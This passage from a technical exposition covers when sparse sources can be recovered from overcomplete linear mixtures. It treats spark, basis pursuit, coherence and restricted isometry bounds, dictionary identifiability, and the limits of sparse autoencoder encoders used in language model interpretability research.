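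Some conclusions hold under any prior. Without noise, every solution for x = (1,1) gives voices 1 and 2 the same value, so the solutions differ only in t. An analyst who doubts the prior can try several and report how much the estimate of t changes. For this x, replacing the Gaussian prior with the Laplace one raises the posterior mean of t only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.71, but raises the mode from 0.67 to 1.

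## When does sparsity make exact recovery possible?

A hard limit on the number of active sources can exclude solutions, while the Laplace prior only favors small values. Suppose the analyst in the running example knows that at most one voice is active at any moment. Of the solutions (1 − t, 1 − t, t) for x = (1,1), only t = 1 leaves a single active voice, so s must be (0,0,1).

A source vector is k-sparse if it has at most k non-zero entries. Exact recovery requires A to be one-to-one on the set of possible source vectors. When that set consists of all k-sparse vectors, a single number determines whether A is one-to-one on it.

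### Spark

The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Every k-sparse source vector is the only k-sparse vector that produces its mixture x if and only if the spark of A is greater than 2k.

To prove this, suppose that two different k-sparse vectors s and s′ give the same x. Then A(s − s′) = 0, and s − s′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. Some set of at most 2k columns of A is therefore linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 2k. Conversely, if the spark is at most 2k, there is a non-zero vector n with A n = 0 and at most 2k non-zero entries. Those entries can be split into two groups of at most k. Let s contain one group and s′ the other with its signs reversed, with zeros elsewhere. Both vectors are k-sparse, they differ because s − s′ = n, and they give the same x because A n = 0.

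In the running matrix no two columns are collinear, but the third is the sum of the first two, so the spark is 3. This is greater than 2, so a voice that speaks alone is always recoverable. It is not greater than 4, so two active voices may not be. For example, x = (1,2) fits

(1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 2).

If loudness cannot be negative, the last of these drops out, but the other two remain.

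Any p + 1 columns in p dimensions are linearly dependent, so an overcomplete matrix has spark at most p + 1, and the number of active sources k can be at most p/2. A generic matrix reaches this limit regardless of how many columns it has. With 200 observed dimensions, a solution with 100 active sources is therefore unique whether there are 300 sources in total or a million.

The spark condition guarantees unique recovery of every k-sparse vector, so it must rule out even coincidental cases in which two such vectors produce the same observation. Theis, Georgiev and Cichocki (2004), in *Robust overcomplete matrix recovery for sparse sources using a generalized Hough transform*, ignore these coincidences and can therefore allow almost twice as many active sources. They state that if every set of p columns of A is linearly independent and at most p − 1 sources are active, the sparse solution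 is unique for all observations outside a set of measure zero.

If three microphones record four voices with mixing columns (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (1,1,1), the spark is 4, which is too small to guarantee unique recovery for every pair of active voices. For example, the observation (1,1,0) could come from voices 1 and 2, each at amplitude 1, or from voice 4 at 1 and voice 3 at −1. But voices 3 and 4 can only produce observations with x₁ = x₂, so they cannot produce (1,2,0), and neither can any other pair except voices 1 and 2. Ambiguous observations like (1,1,0) are rare because the observations from each pair of voices form a plane, and two such planes meet only in a line. If the active voices have continuously distributed amplitudes, the observation falls on one of these lines with probability zero.

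With p active sources, even this weaker uniqueness fails, because any p linearly independent columns can produce any x. In the running example, the observation (1,2) has three explanations, one for each pair of columns in the matrix.

### Finding the sparse solution

The sparse solution can be hard to find even when it is known to be unique. With 100 active sources out of a million, there are about 10⁴⁴² possible supports (sets of active sources), too many for any computer to try. The usual alternative is basis pursuit, the linear programme behind the Laplace mode, which minimises the sum of absolute values over the solution set. It works without knowing k. Although it almost never recovers Laplace sources exactly, it can recover sparse sources exactly.

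One guarantee uses the overlaps between columns. Scale the columns of A to unit length, and let the mutual coherence μ be the largest value of |a_i·a_j| for two different columns. If

k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

then minimising the sum of absolute values returns every k-sparse source vector exactly.

The proof starts from the fact that any other solution has the form s + n with A n = 0. Taking the inner product of A n with a_j shows that |n_j| is at most μ times the sum of the other |n_i|, and so at most μ/(1 + μ) times the sum of all of them. The condition on k then means that the k positions where s is active contribute less than half of the sum of all |n_i|. Adding n to s can lower the sum of absolute values only in those positions, and it raises the sum by more in the others, so every other solution has a larger sum than s.

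With unit-length columns, the matrix in the running example has μ = 1/√2 and the bound is about 1.21, so the method finds any single active voice. But if the third column is shortened to (0.4, 0.4), as in the previous section, the method misses voice 3 at x = (1,1), even though the spark is still 3 and voice 3 is still the only single voice that explains x.

Coherence is easy to compute, but its guarantee is weak. The Welch bound implies that μ cannot be much below 1/√p when m is much larger than p. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that guarantees of this type therefore hold only for sparsities up to order √p. For a million sources in 4,096 dimensions, the coherence bound above covers at most 32 active sources.

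Pairwise overlaps give a weak guarantee because the proof assumes that they always add up in the worst possible way. The restricted isometry property looks at larger groups of columns. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, define it, A has this property of order r with constant δ_r if

(1 − δ_r)|h|² ≤ |A h|² ≤ (1 + δ_r)|h|²

for every r-sparse vector h. If δ_2k is below 1, A sends no non-zero 2k-sparse vector to zero, so the spark exceeds 2k. A smaller constant gives more. According to Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, δ_2k < √2 − 1, or about 0.41, guarantees that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector and that bounded noise causes only a bounded error. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The running matrix with unit-length columns has δ₂ ≈ 0.71, which is too large, yet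 basis pursuit finds any single voice.

Random matrices have the restricted isometry property with high probability once p is of order k log(m/k). For any fixed set of 2k columns, the probability that a random matrix fails to nearly preserve lengths falls exponentially as p grows. The logarithm of the number of such sets is of order k log(m/k), so a p of that order makes failure on any of them unlikely. The required number of observed dimensions therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of active sources and only logarithmically with the total number of sources.

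Few matrices outside these random families have such a guarantee. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that computing the spark is typically intractable, and Shi and colleagues warn that applying the theory to a trained network requires checking that its matrix has the necessary property.

### Reading the sources with one fixed matrix

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies recovery with a linear decoder. Here x holds the activations of p neurons in a language model, and the sources are features of the text, such as whether it is about dogs. Later layers can easily use a feature they can read from a fixed weighted sum of activations, so the goal is a matrix B such that every entry of Bᵀx is within ε of the corresponding source, for every k-sparse s with entries between −1 and 1. This requires less accuracy than exact recovery but more dimensions.

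They prove that order k² log m dimensions are enough. Let B = A, with unit-length columns. The reading for source j is then

a_j·x = s_j + the sum of s_i(a_j·a_i) over the other active sources i,

so the error is at most kμ. It stays below ε if μ is below ε/k, and random columns achieve this once p is of order k² log m/ε².

A proof of the lower bound has to allow for a B that differs from A. If we remove voice 2 from the running example, the remaining columns are only 45° apart, but we can still read both voices exactly with the inverse matrix. Overlap between the columns of A alone therefore doesn't prove that a linear reading fails.

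Garg and colleagues study the product BᵀA instead. Its entry in row i and column j is the response of reading i to source j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the rank is at most p. Alon proved that a low-rank matrix with such a diagonal must have a large off-diagonal entry. Garg and colleagues apply this result to every large enough subset of the sources, then count the large entries using Turán's theorem from graph theory. If p is too small, some reading i responds to at least 2k other sources by more than ε/k each, and at least k of these responses have the same sign. When those k sources are fully active and source i is silent, reading i is wrong by more than ε. So p must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

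Passing each reading through a threshold does not change this growth. Garg and colleagues show that the same bound holds when the sources are 0 or 1 and the decoder only has to decide which are 1, even if it adds a bias to each reading and then applies an increasing activation function. The trained encoders in the next section have this form.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the size of the difference with a million sources, 100 of them active. With natural logarithms and all constants set to one, k log(m/k) is about 920, while (k²/log k) log(m/k) is 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 activations per layer, which is between the two.

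Neither 920 nor 20,000 dimensions is a proven requirement. For a matrix with random Gaussian entries, basis pursuit starts to succeed on a given sparse vector at about 1,300 dimensions, according to the standard theory. The theorem for linear reading assumes that ε is greater than k^(3/2)√5/√m, which is 2.24 in this example. A decoder that reports zero for every source has a smaller error than that, because no source exceeds 1 in size. With 100 active sources, the theorem covers an ε below ½ only if there are more than 20 million sources in total. The version for 0/1 sources does not restrict ε in this way, but it also leaves the constant unspecified. With the constants written out, the random construction in the upper bound needs about 2.2 million dimensions for ε = ½, which is more than one per source. So Garg and colleagues have proved that the two requirements grow at different rates,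 but not that linear reading needs 20,000 dimensions in this example.

The k² is also the price of a guarantee for every support at once. Vompa fixes the set of active sources first and then draws the columns of A at random. The overlaps now have random signs and mostly cancel, so the error grows like √(k/p). Without noise, about

(2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

dimensions are enough to bring every reading within ε of its source with probability at least 1 − δ. This is proportional to k, as for basis pursuit. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove a related result for 0/1 sources with random supports. For suitable matrices with low coherence, a single linear step followed by a bias and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, finds the active sources with high probability. The expected number of active sources can be as large as order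 p/log m.

Even in the typical case, linear reading can report many false sources. Suppose that 100 of the million sources have the value 1, the rest are silent, and p is 4,096. With random columns, the readings of the silent sources have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a threshold at ½ would report roughly 700 of them as active, or about seven false sources for every true one.

The table compares the dimensions needed for a million sources with 100 active.

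| Decoder | Guarantee | Dimensions p |
|---|---|---|
| Search over all supports | Exact for almost every sparse vector, generic A | 101 |
| Search over all supports | Exact for every sparse vector, generic A | 200 |
| Basis pursuit | Exact for every sparse vector, from restricted isometry | order k log(m/k), 920 with constant one |
| Basis pursuit | Exact for every sparse vector, from coherence | at least 38,000 |
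| Fixed matrix | Within ½ for one given support, with probability 99% | 15,300 is enough |
| Fixed matrix | Within ε for every support | order (k²/log k) log(m/k), 20,000 with constant one |

### When the mixing matrix is unknown

All of these decoders use A. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out, the equation x = A s cannot determine A by itself, since A s equals (A M)(M⁻¹s) for any invertible matrix M. The ICA theorem excludes these alternatives by requiring independent sources. Sparsity can also exclude them, because the alternative sources M⁻¹s must be k-sparse too. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) show that when k is less than m, the only invertible matrices that keep every k-sparse vector k-sparse are those that reorder and rescale its entries.

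The simplest case is a conversation in which at most one person speaks at a time. Suppose the analyst in the running example knows this, knows that there are three voices, and observes (2,0), (0,1) and (3,3). Each observation must be a multiple of one column of A. The three points lie on different lines through the origin, so each line must contain one of the three columns. These three observations determine A up to order and scale. The voices are nevertheless far from independent, because whenever one speaks, the other two must be silent.

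For larger k, Hillar and Sommer assume that A has spark greater than 2k and ask when a set of observations has only one k-sparse explanation. The alternative matrix B can be any matrix that also has m columns. Their proof first matches the supports of A with those of B. Suppose the data include many observations from each support of A, with source values in general position. B has only finitely many supports, so at least k of the observations from one support of A must share a support in B. Those k observations span the same space as the k active columns of A, so k columns of B must span it as well.

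The next step is to intersect these spaces. With k = 2, the plane through a₁ and a₂ meets the plane through a₁ and a₃ only in the line through a₁. B has the same planes, so one of its columns must lie on that line. For larger k, repeating the step lowers the dimension by one each time until only lines are left. Once A is known, the spark condition also determines the source values that produced each observation.

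Five sources in four dimensions, with at most two active at once, give ten possible active pairs. Hillar and Sommer's main theorem guarantees uniqueness with 200 suitably chosen source vectors, and the same 200 work for every A with spark 5. For a given A and random source values, three observations from each pair, 30 in all, are enough with probability one. If the pairs are also random, their bound for a 95% chance of success is 600 observations, though by direct count 90 are enough for every pair to appear at least three times with that probability.

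These numbers grow with the number of supports, so the theorem would require more than 10⁴⁴² observations for 100 active sources out of a million. Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which learning succeeds with much less data than their bounds require, and they leave open how far the bounds can be lowered. They do not prove that any learning algorithm will find the unique answer, since the usual ones can get stuck in a poor solution.

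Theis and colleagues give an algorithm for up to p − 1 active sources, based on the same geometry. In one test, they mixed four sources into three channels, with at most two sources active in each of 1,000 samples. The observations then lie in six planes, one for each pair of columns, and each column lies where three of the planes meet. The algorithm finds the planes by counting how many observations lie in each plane through the origin and picking the six with the highest counts. It recovered the matrix with very little error, and the estimated sources had signal-to-noise ratios of 36 to 38 decibels. With 1% Gaussian noise, the average ratio fell to 20 decibels. Replacing 80% of the samples with Gaussian outliers did not make the estimate of the matrix worse, because the remaining 20% were still concentrated on the six planes.

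Exact recovery requires the supports to vary. If voices 1 and 2 in this test were only ever active together, with no other voice, the data would determine the plane containing their columns but not the columns themselves. Theis and colleagues therefore require every combination of active sources to occur often enough. *Sparse component analysis and blind source separation of underdetermined mixtures* (2005) also gives conditions that depend only on the observations, which is useful because the analyst cannot see the supports.

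### Sparsity compared with independence

The ICA theorem and the sparsity theorems both determine A up to order and scale, but from different assumptions. The ICA theorem assumes independent non-Gaussian sources, no two collinear columns and knowledge of the exact distribution of x, but it allows all the sources to be active at once. The sparsity theorems allow any dependence among the source values and require only finitely many noiseless observations. They also determine the source values, in every case or almost every case. But they require that fewer than p sources be active at once and that larger sets of columns, not just pairs, be linearly independent.

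Independence and sparsity can each determine the mixing matrix in cases where the other cannot. If the three voices are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the ICA theorem determines the matrix in the running example. Sparsity gives no information here, because any three columns can explain every observation with two active voices, provided no two columns are collinear. In the conversation without interruptions, sparsity determines the matrix and the ICA theorem does not.

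The two sets of assumptions cannot both hold exactly. If m independent sources are each active with positive probability, all m are sometimes active together, which breaks any limit k below m. The conflict is mild for large models. If a million independent sources are each active one time in ten thousand, the average number active is 100, and more than 130 are active in under 0.2% of observations.

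The mostly silent voices of the first section are in between, since about 972 of their 1,000 observations contain at most one voice. If loudness varies continuously, two or three active voices almost never produce a point on one of the three lines. The analyst can therefore recover the sources exactly in those 972 observations and tell which 28 still need a prior. Theis and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for earlier methods that combine sparse priors with independence. Those methods need less sparsity but cannot guarantee that the sources are identifiable.

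If even one observed point lies off the three lines, at least two voices were active, so the assumption of one speaker at a time is false. The assumption could also be false when every point lies on a line, because voices 1 and 2 at equal loudness look the same as voice 3 alone.

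## What can a sparse autoencoder's encoder compute?

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every observation. Researchers who study language models often have billions of observations, so they usually train a sparse autoencoder instead. This small neural network estimates the source values in a single pass. As with the linear decoders in the previous section, x holds the activations of p neurons, the sources are features of the text, and each token (a word or part of a word) gives one observation.

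Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, allowing for 512 to 131,072 sources. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, allowed for 16 million sources in GPT-4.

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder computes estimated source values ŝ from x, and the decoder uses them to reconstruct x:

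ŝ = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = D ŝ + c

W has m rows and p columns, D has p rows and m columns, and b and c are vectors of constants called biases. Each row of W belongs to one encoder unit, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and replaces a negative result by zero. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ(|ŝ₁| + … + |ŝ_m|),

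where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

Newer designs replace the ReLU. Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the k largest weighted sums and sets the others to zero. This lets them drop the penalty, which also shrinks the values of the active sources. JumpReLU keeps a number unchanged if it exceeds a positive threshold and otherwise returns zero. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines both ideas. During training, its autoencoders keep the largest values across a batch of observations, with an average of k per observation. After training, they apply a fixed threshold to each value.

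### Decoder and mixing matrix, encoder and inference

Apart from the constant c, the decoder has the same form as x = A s. Its matrix D corresponds to the mixing matrix A, and the encoder infers s from one x. An autoencoder can therefore have a perfect decoder and a poor encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues draw the same distinction between dictionary identifiability and code-level identifiability, their name for recoverability.

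They also warn against confusing linear representation, where x = A s, with linear accessibility, where some matrix returns s from x.

The parallel with ICA does not extend to how training finds the decoder. The ICA theorem compares distributions of x under independent sources, whereas training minimises reconstruction error plus a sparsity term. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026), citing earlier work, interprets minimising this loss as a search for the most probable source values under Gaussian noise and a prior that favours sparsity. The loss uses only the source vector that the encoder returns, which may not be the most probable one, whereas a likelihood integrates over all possible source vectors.

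Even if the encoder found the most probable source values, the decoder that minimises the loss could differ from A, as the earlier example with two Laplace sources showed. This can happen even when the distribution of x determines A. A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the decoder matches A either. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited units could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active unit per input (k = 1), by spreading its columns densely over the whole space, and still reveal no structure.

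### One active source

Suppose that exactly one voice in the running example is active at a time, with a positive loudness r that varies. The possible observations are (r,0), (0,r) and (r,r), and the source values are easy to recover:

s₃ = min(x₁, x₂), s₁ = x₁ − s₃ and s₂ = x₂ − s₃.

ReLU units can return the first two voices exactly, as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). A unit for voice 3 would be ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where b now includes the effect of c. To return r at (r,r) for every loudness r, it needs w₁ + w₂ = 1 and b = 0. To output 0 at (r,0) and (0,r), it then needs w₁ ≤ 0 and w₂ ≤ 0. No unit can meet all these conditions, because two non-positive numbers cannot add up to 1.

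A second layer is enough to solve the problem, since for non-negative recordings

min(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The single unit fails because the third column is the sum of the other two, so a weighted sum that is not positive on those two cannot be positive on the third. By Farkas' lemma, a ReLU unit can recover a non-negative source that is only ever active alone if and only if the source's column is not a combination of the other columns with non-negative coefficients. Three unit-length columns 120° apart would meet this condition. If a unit's weights equaled its source's column, its weighted sum would be r for that source and −r/2 for the others, and ReLU would set the negative values to zero.

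The failure also affects which solutions training rewards. Suppose the autoencoder has the true matrix as its decoder, has no biases and reconstructs every input perfectly. The only way to write (r,0) as a non-negative combination of the three columns is r times the first, so unit 3 must output zero there, and likewise at (0,r). Its encoder weights are therefore non-positive, so it also outputs zero at (r,r). The autoencoder then has to reconstruct (r,r) as voices 1 and 2 speaking together. Its reconstruction error is zero, but it never detects voice 3.

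If the active voice always has loudness 1, a ReLU unit with a bias can separate voice 3 from the other two. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) returns 1 at (1,1) and 0 at (1,0) and (0,1). If loudness varies, a JumpReLU unit can use a threshold instead, provided the greatest loudness is less than twice the smallest. With weights ½ and ½, its weighted sum is r at (r,r) but only r/2 at (r,0) and (0,r).

TopK with k = 1 recovers a single active source at every loudness if the columns of D are scaled to unit length and W is the transpose of D. When only source j is active, with value r, unit j computes r and every other unit i computes r(a_i·a_j), which is smaller because no two columns are collinear. Keeping only the largest value therefore gives the right source at the right size, however many sources there are. At (r,r) the three weighted sums are r, r and √2 r, and the last is the correct value of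 source 3 now that its column is (1,1)/√2. Gao and colleagues also start training with W equal to the transpose of D, though they do so to prevent units from going permanently silent.

### Two active sources

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that once two sources may be active together, an encoder consisting of one linear map and one nonlinearity has a non-zero amortisation gap, meaning that it is less accurate than the best per-sample inference. The theorem assumes that at most K sources are active, with K at least 2, and that A has the restricted isometry property, so that an algorithm working on each observation separately could recover the sources.

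The proof assumes a ReLU encoder without biases. Let G = W A, an m by m matrix whose entry G_ij is the input to unit i's ReLU when only source j is active, with value 1.

When only source i is active, with value 1, unit i must return 1, so G_ii = 1. When only another source j is active, unit i must return 0, so G_ij ≤ 0. When sources i and j both have the value 1, unit i must still return 1, so G_ii + G_ij = 1 and therefore G_ij = 0. This holds for every pair, so G is the identity matrix, which has rank m. But G is the product of W and A, so its rank is at most p, which is less than m.

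The matrix from the previous section with columns (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (1,1,1) gives a small example. Let the four sources be non-negative, with at most two active. At least one microphone then picks up nothing except voice 4, so

s₄ = min(x₁, x₂, x₃),

and subtracting s₄ from each recording gives the other three voices. If only one voice were active at a time, the unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂) would return voice 1 correctly. But when voices 1 and 2 are active together, it returns their difference or zero. To be right for every pair that includes voice 1, the unit must give weight 1 to the first microphone and 0 to the other two, and then it mistakes voice 4 for voice 1.

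The argument also shows that if a source of variable size can be active alongside any other single source, an exact ReLU unit for it must have zero response to all the others. The weighted sum is then already correct, so the ReLU never changes it. The unit can therefore recover the source only if a weighted sum alone could, and for a generic overcomplete A, no source can be recovered that way.

The theorem's illustration is less convincing. It shows three sources in two dimensions, two of which are active. The spark is at most 3, so if the sources can take any real value, as the theorem assumes, no method could recover them all. An encoder's failure in this example is due to missing information, not an amortisation gap.

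### Which sources and activation functions the theorem covers

The theorem allows active sources to take real values of either sign, and the proof requires the encoder to return their absolute values. A ReLU unit cannot do this even with one source and one observed dimension, because max(0, w x) is zero for one of the two signs. The theorem as stated therefore holds for a reason unrelated to overcompleteness. The case with non-negative sources is the informative one, and the proof works there unchanged because it only adds source vectors.

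O'Neill and colleagues state that the result extends to encoders with biases. This is easy to confirm when each source takes at least two positive values, because the encoder can return both correctly only if the bias is zero. If the sources are 0 or 1, the bias can be non-zero, but G_ij must still be zero for i ≠ j by the argument about pairs, and G_ii must be at least 1. G again has rank m, so a ReLU encoder still fails.

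However, an encoder for 0/1 sources could replace the ReLU with a step function, which returns 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. In the four-voice example, if at most two voices are on, voice 1 is on exactly when 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 2x₃ exceeds ½, and similar rules work for voices 2 and 3. Voice 4 is on exactly when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ exceeds 2½. One linear map and one nonlinearity can therefore recover overcomplete sources exactly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose assumptions exclude 0/1 sources.

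The proof covers only ReLU, but its conclusion also holds for JumpReLU and TopK when source sizes vary. Both leave the values they keep unchanged, so unit i is correct for all sizes of sources i and j only if G_ij = 0. No function applied separately to each weighted sum can recover the sources if active sources can have any size between zero and some maximum. If G_ij is not zero, adding a little of source j changes unit i's weighted sum exactly as a small change in source i would, so the function returns the same output in both cases.

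| Encoder | One source active, 0 or 1 | One source active, variable size | Two sources active, variable sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Exact, with a bias | Fails for source 3 | Fails |
| JumpReLU | Exact | Exact if the largest size is less than twice the smallest | Fails |
| TopK, with k equal to the number active | Exact | Exact | Fails |

The first two columns of results are for the running matrix, with unit-length columns for TopK. The last column of results is for a generic overcomplete matrix.

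TopK can select the right sources but get their values wrong, or it can select the wrong sources. Suppose the fourth column of the four-voice matrix is scaled to unit length and W is the transpose of D. If sources 1 and 4 both have the value 1, the weighted sums are about 1.58, 0.58, 0.58 and 1.58. Keeping the top two selects the right sources but overestimates both by 58%. If sources 1 and 2 have the value 1 instead, the weighted sums are 1, 1, 0 and about 1.15, so TopK selects source 4 even though it has the value 0.

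Gao and colleagues tested whether trained autoencoders give their active units values of the wrong size. They kept the decoder and the set of active units fixed and searched for the non-zero values that best reconstructed x. The reconstruction error fell noticeably for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders. The values tended to rise in the ReLU autoencoders, as expected if the sparsity penalty had shrunk them, while the changes in the TopK autoencoders were smaller and had no preferred direction. Neither encoder had therefore found the best values for its active units, though the test doesn't show whether those were the right units. In the four-voice example, refitting the values would correct the first error completely, but in the second it would only improve the reconstruction from the wrong pair of sources.

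### Earlier results on recovery

Rangamani and coauthors (2018) and Nguyen and coauthors (2019) had already proved that ReLU autoencoders can recover sparse sources. O'Neill and colleagues argue that these results don't contradict the new theorem. The earlier proofs assume that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary and that the sources come from a particular random distribution. They also allow approximate values or a small probability of error, whereas the new theorem requires exact recovery of every K-sparse source vector in a single pass. The theorem doesn't cover encoders that have several layers or refine their estimates repeatedly.

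Whether recovery must be exact or only approximate probably matters more here than whether the sources are worst-case or typical. For a generic A, a row of W can be orthogonal to at most p − 1 columns. With far more sources than dimensions, each unit therefore responds to most of the other sources, and its value is usually slightly wrong when several are active. Exact recovery thus fails almost all the time, not only in the worst case. But the errors may be small enough to ignore, as in the previous section's results on reading sources with one fixed matrix. The theorem puts no lower bound on the gap, so we can't use it to judge whether the gap matters in practice.

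*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* uses a closed-form solution of the training problem to reach a compatible conclusion, that sparse autoencoders generally fail to fully recover the true sources unless the sources are extremely sparse.

### How large the gap is in simulations

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 sources, 8 dimensions and exactly 3 active sources per observation, with standard Gaussian values. A generic 8 by 16 matrix has spark 9, so the source values are unique once the dictionary is known. They compared four methods:

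- a sparse autoencoder with the usual one-layer encoder;
- an autoencoder whose encoder is a multilayer perceptron, a network with at least one hidden layer between input and output;
- sparse coding, which optimises the source values for each observation by gradient descent;
- a trained sparse autoencoder with its decoder kept and its encoder replaced by the same kind of optimisation.

They use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average absolute correlation between true and estimated sources after the best matching. They also apply it to the dictionary's columns.

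In the first experiment, the two encoders were trained directly on the true source values. This is the cleanest comparison of what they can compute, because no dictionary is involved. The best multilayer encoder, with 1,024 hidden units, ended with an MCC about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder's. Wider multilayer encoders reached a higher MCC, but all of them overtook the one-layer encoder after about the same total computation.

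Next, they fixed the decoder at the true dictionary and trained the encoders to reconstruct x. The multilayer encoders again did nearly 10% better than the one-layer encoder. Optimising each observation separately, starting from the one-layer encoder's output, did best, with an MCC of about 0.75. Some of its lead may come from the objective because, as stated in the paper, the per-sample objective includes a sparsity penalty and the objective for the trained encoders does not. Without such a penalty, many source vectors reconstruct x equally well.

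In the third experiment, the methods learned both the dictionary and the source values from 1,024 observations and were tested on another 1,024. Sparse coding estimated the source values best, with an MCC more than 10% above the rest. The other three methods had similar MCCs, with the multilayer encoder slightly ahead. For the dictionary, sparse coding and the multilayer autoencoder both beat the standard autoencoder by about 10%. There are 560 ways to choose 3 active sources out of 16, so the training data contained fewer than two observations per combination on average.

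Replacing the encoder helped when the dictionary was correct but made little difference when the dictionary was one the autoencoder had learned. Barin-Pacela and colleagues later studied this contrast directly.

The active source values are Gaussian, so half of them are negative, and a ReLU can't output negative values. Even a unit that returned every positive value exactly and zero for every negative one would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with its source. If the encoders end in a ReLU, as in the proof, part of their shortfall comes from this limit rather than from having more sources than dimensions. But the multilayer encoder has the same final nonlinearity, so this limit alone doesn't explain its advantage over the one-layer encoder.

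The per-sample result of 0.75 is also far from perfect recovery. These experiments compare particular implementations, and the best possible inference might do much better. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their implementations were basic. A standard dictionary-learning program with a more refined algorithm for computing the source values beat all of them on the same kind of data.

They varied the conditions in several ways:

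- With 1,000 sources, 200 dimensions, 20 active sources and 500,000 observations, they again trained encoders on the true source values. The advantage of the multilayer encoders was slightly larger than in the small experiment.
- When they varied the numbers of sources and dimensions, with 3 or 9 active sources, sparse coding beat the standard autoencoder almost everywhere. The multilayer and one-layer encoders performed about equally, so the advantage of extra layers is less consistent than the first experiment suggests.
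- When some sources were much more common and larger than others, the MCC of the multilayer encoders trained on true values rose from about 0.6 to 0.8. With the dictionary also unknown, the scores fell from between 0.7 and 0.8 to between 0.5 and 0.6. Sparse coding still led, by less.
- Adding biases made no statistically significant difference to the standard autoencoder.

### Encoders for GPT-2

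O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They used 406 million tokens of web text and looked for 16,896 sources in 768 dimensions. The methods were a standard sparse autoencoder, one with a hidden layer of 8,448 units in its encoder, and a form of sparse coding that took 100 optimisation steps for each batch.

Nobody knows the true sources of these activations, so the researchers couldn't calculate an MCC. Instead, they measured how well short explanations predicted when each estimated source was active. For 500 randomly chosen sources per method, they showed the language model GPT-4o the ten tokens with the highest activation and the output words that the source made more or less likely, then asked it for an explanation. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the source.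 They scored the predictions with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of predicted activations that were right with the share of real activations that were found.

| Method | Median F1 | Normalised reconstruction error | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | about 0.6 | 0.061 | 35.7 |
| Multilayer encoder | 0.83 | 0.055 | 31.1 |
| Sparse coding | about 0.6 | 0.070 | 18.6, after removing tiny values |

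The multilayer encoder had the best explanations and the lowest reconstruction error, and it used slightly fewer active sources than the standard encoder. But 22% of its units never became active, compared with 11% for the standard encoder. The result is good evidence that a more powerful encoder need not produce less interpretable sources. It is weaker evidence about whether the encoder infers the correct sources, since a source that is easy to describe may still differ from the one that produced the activations. Each method also learned its own dictionary, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the encoder.

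Sparse coding's low score is also hard to interpret because the method optimises the source values for each observation, so it should have done well if a smaller amortisation gap were enough to make sources easier to explain. O'Neill and colleagues think poor tuning probably lowered its score, and they say the multilayer encoder's advantage still needs an explanation. They add that descriptions based only on a source's strongest activations can miss what it does at lower levels. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU autoencoders, and their main simulations used independent sources with a constant number active, which real activations may not have.

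Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder because they needed to process billions of observations, and because they were concerned that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover sources that the language model itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder's encoder resembles the model's own layers, so its limits should be similar. The running example partly supports this reasoning, since one ReLU neuron in the next layer could not read voice 3 exactly either. But two layers could, and a language model has many. O'Neill and colleagues similarly object that a layer's activations already result from several rounds of computation, so restricting the encoder to a single step seems too strict. A one-layer encoder is a reasonable choice for finding what the next layer can read directly, but a poor one for finding every source that contributed to x.

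## Do sparse autoencoders fail at the dictionary or at inference?

The simulations by O'Neill and colleagues are consistent with two diagnoses. The encoder may infer the sources badly, in which case a better encoder would solve the problem. Or the decoder's columns may point in the wrong directions, in which case even perfect inference would return the wrong sources. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to separate the two and concluded that the dictionary is the bottleneck, but their experiments only partly support this.

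### Testing the encoder and the dictionary separately

They mix m sources with a random Gaussian matrix. In most experiments ten sources are active at a time, each with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the training data, source 1 is active only with sources from the first half of the list, while in the held-out data it is active with sources from the second half. An encoder that has merely learned which sources tend to occur together should do worse on these new combinations.

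For per-sample inference they use FISTA (the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), which minimises

½|x − D ŝ|² + λ(|ŝ₁| + … + |ŝ_m|)

for one observation x at a time. Each iteration takes a gradient step that reduces the reconstruction error. It then moves every estimated source value towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero, and a momentum term speeds up the process. The objective is convex, so with enough iterations the starting point doesn't matter.

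Barin-Pacela and colleagues run FISTA with three kinds of dictionary:

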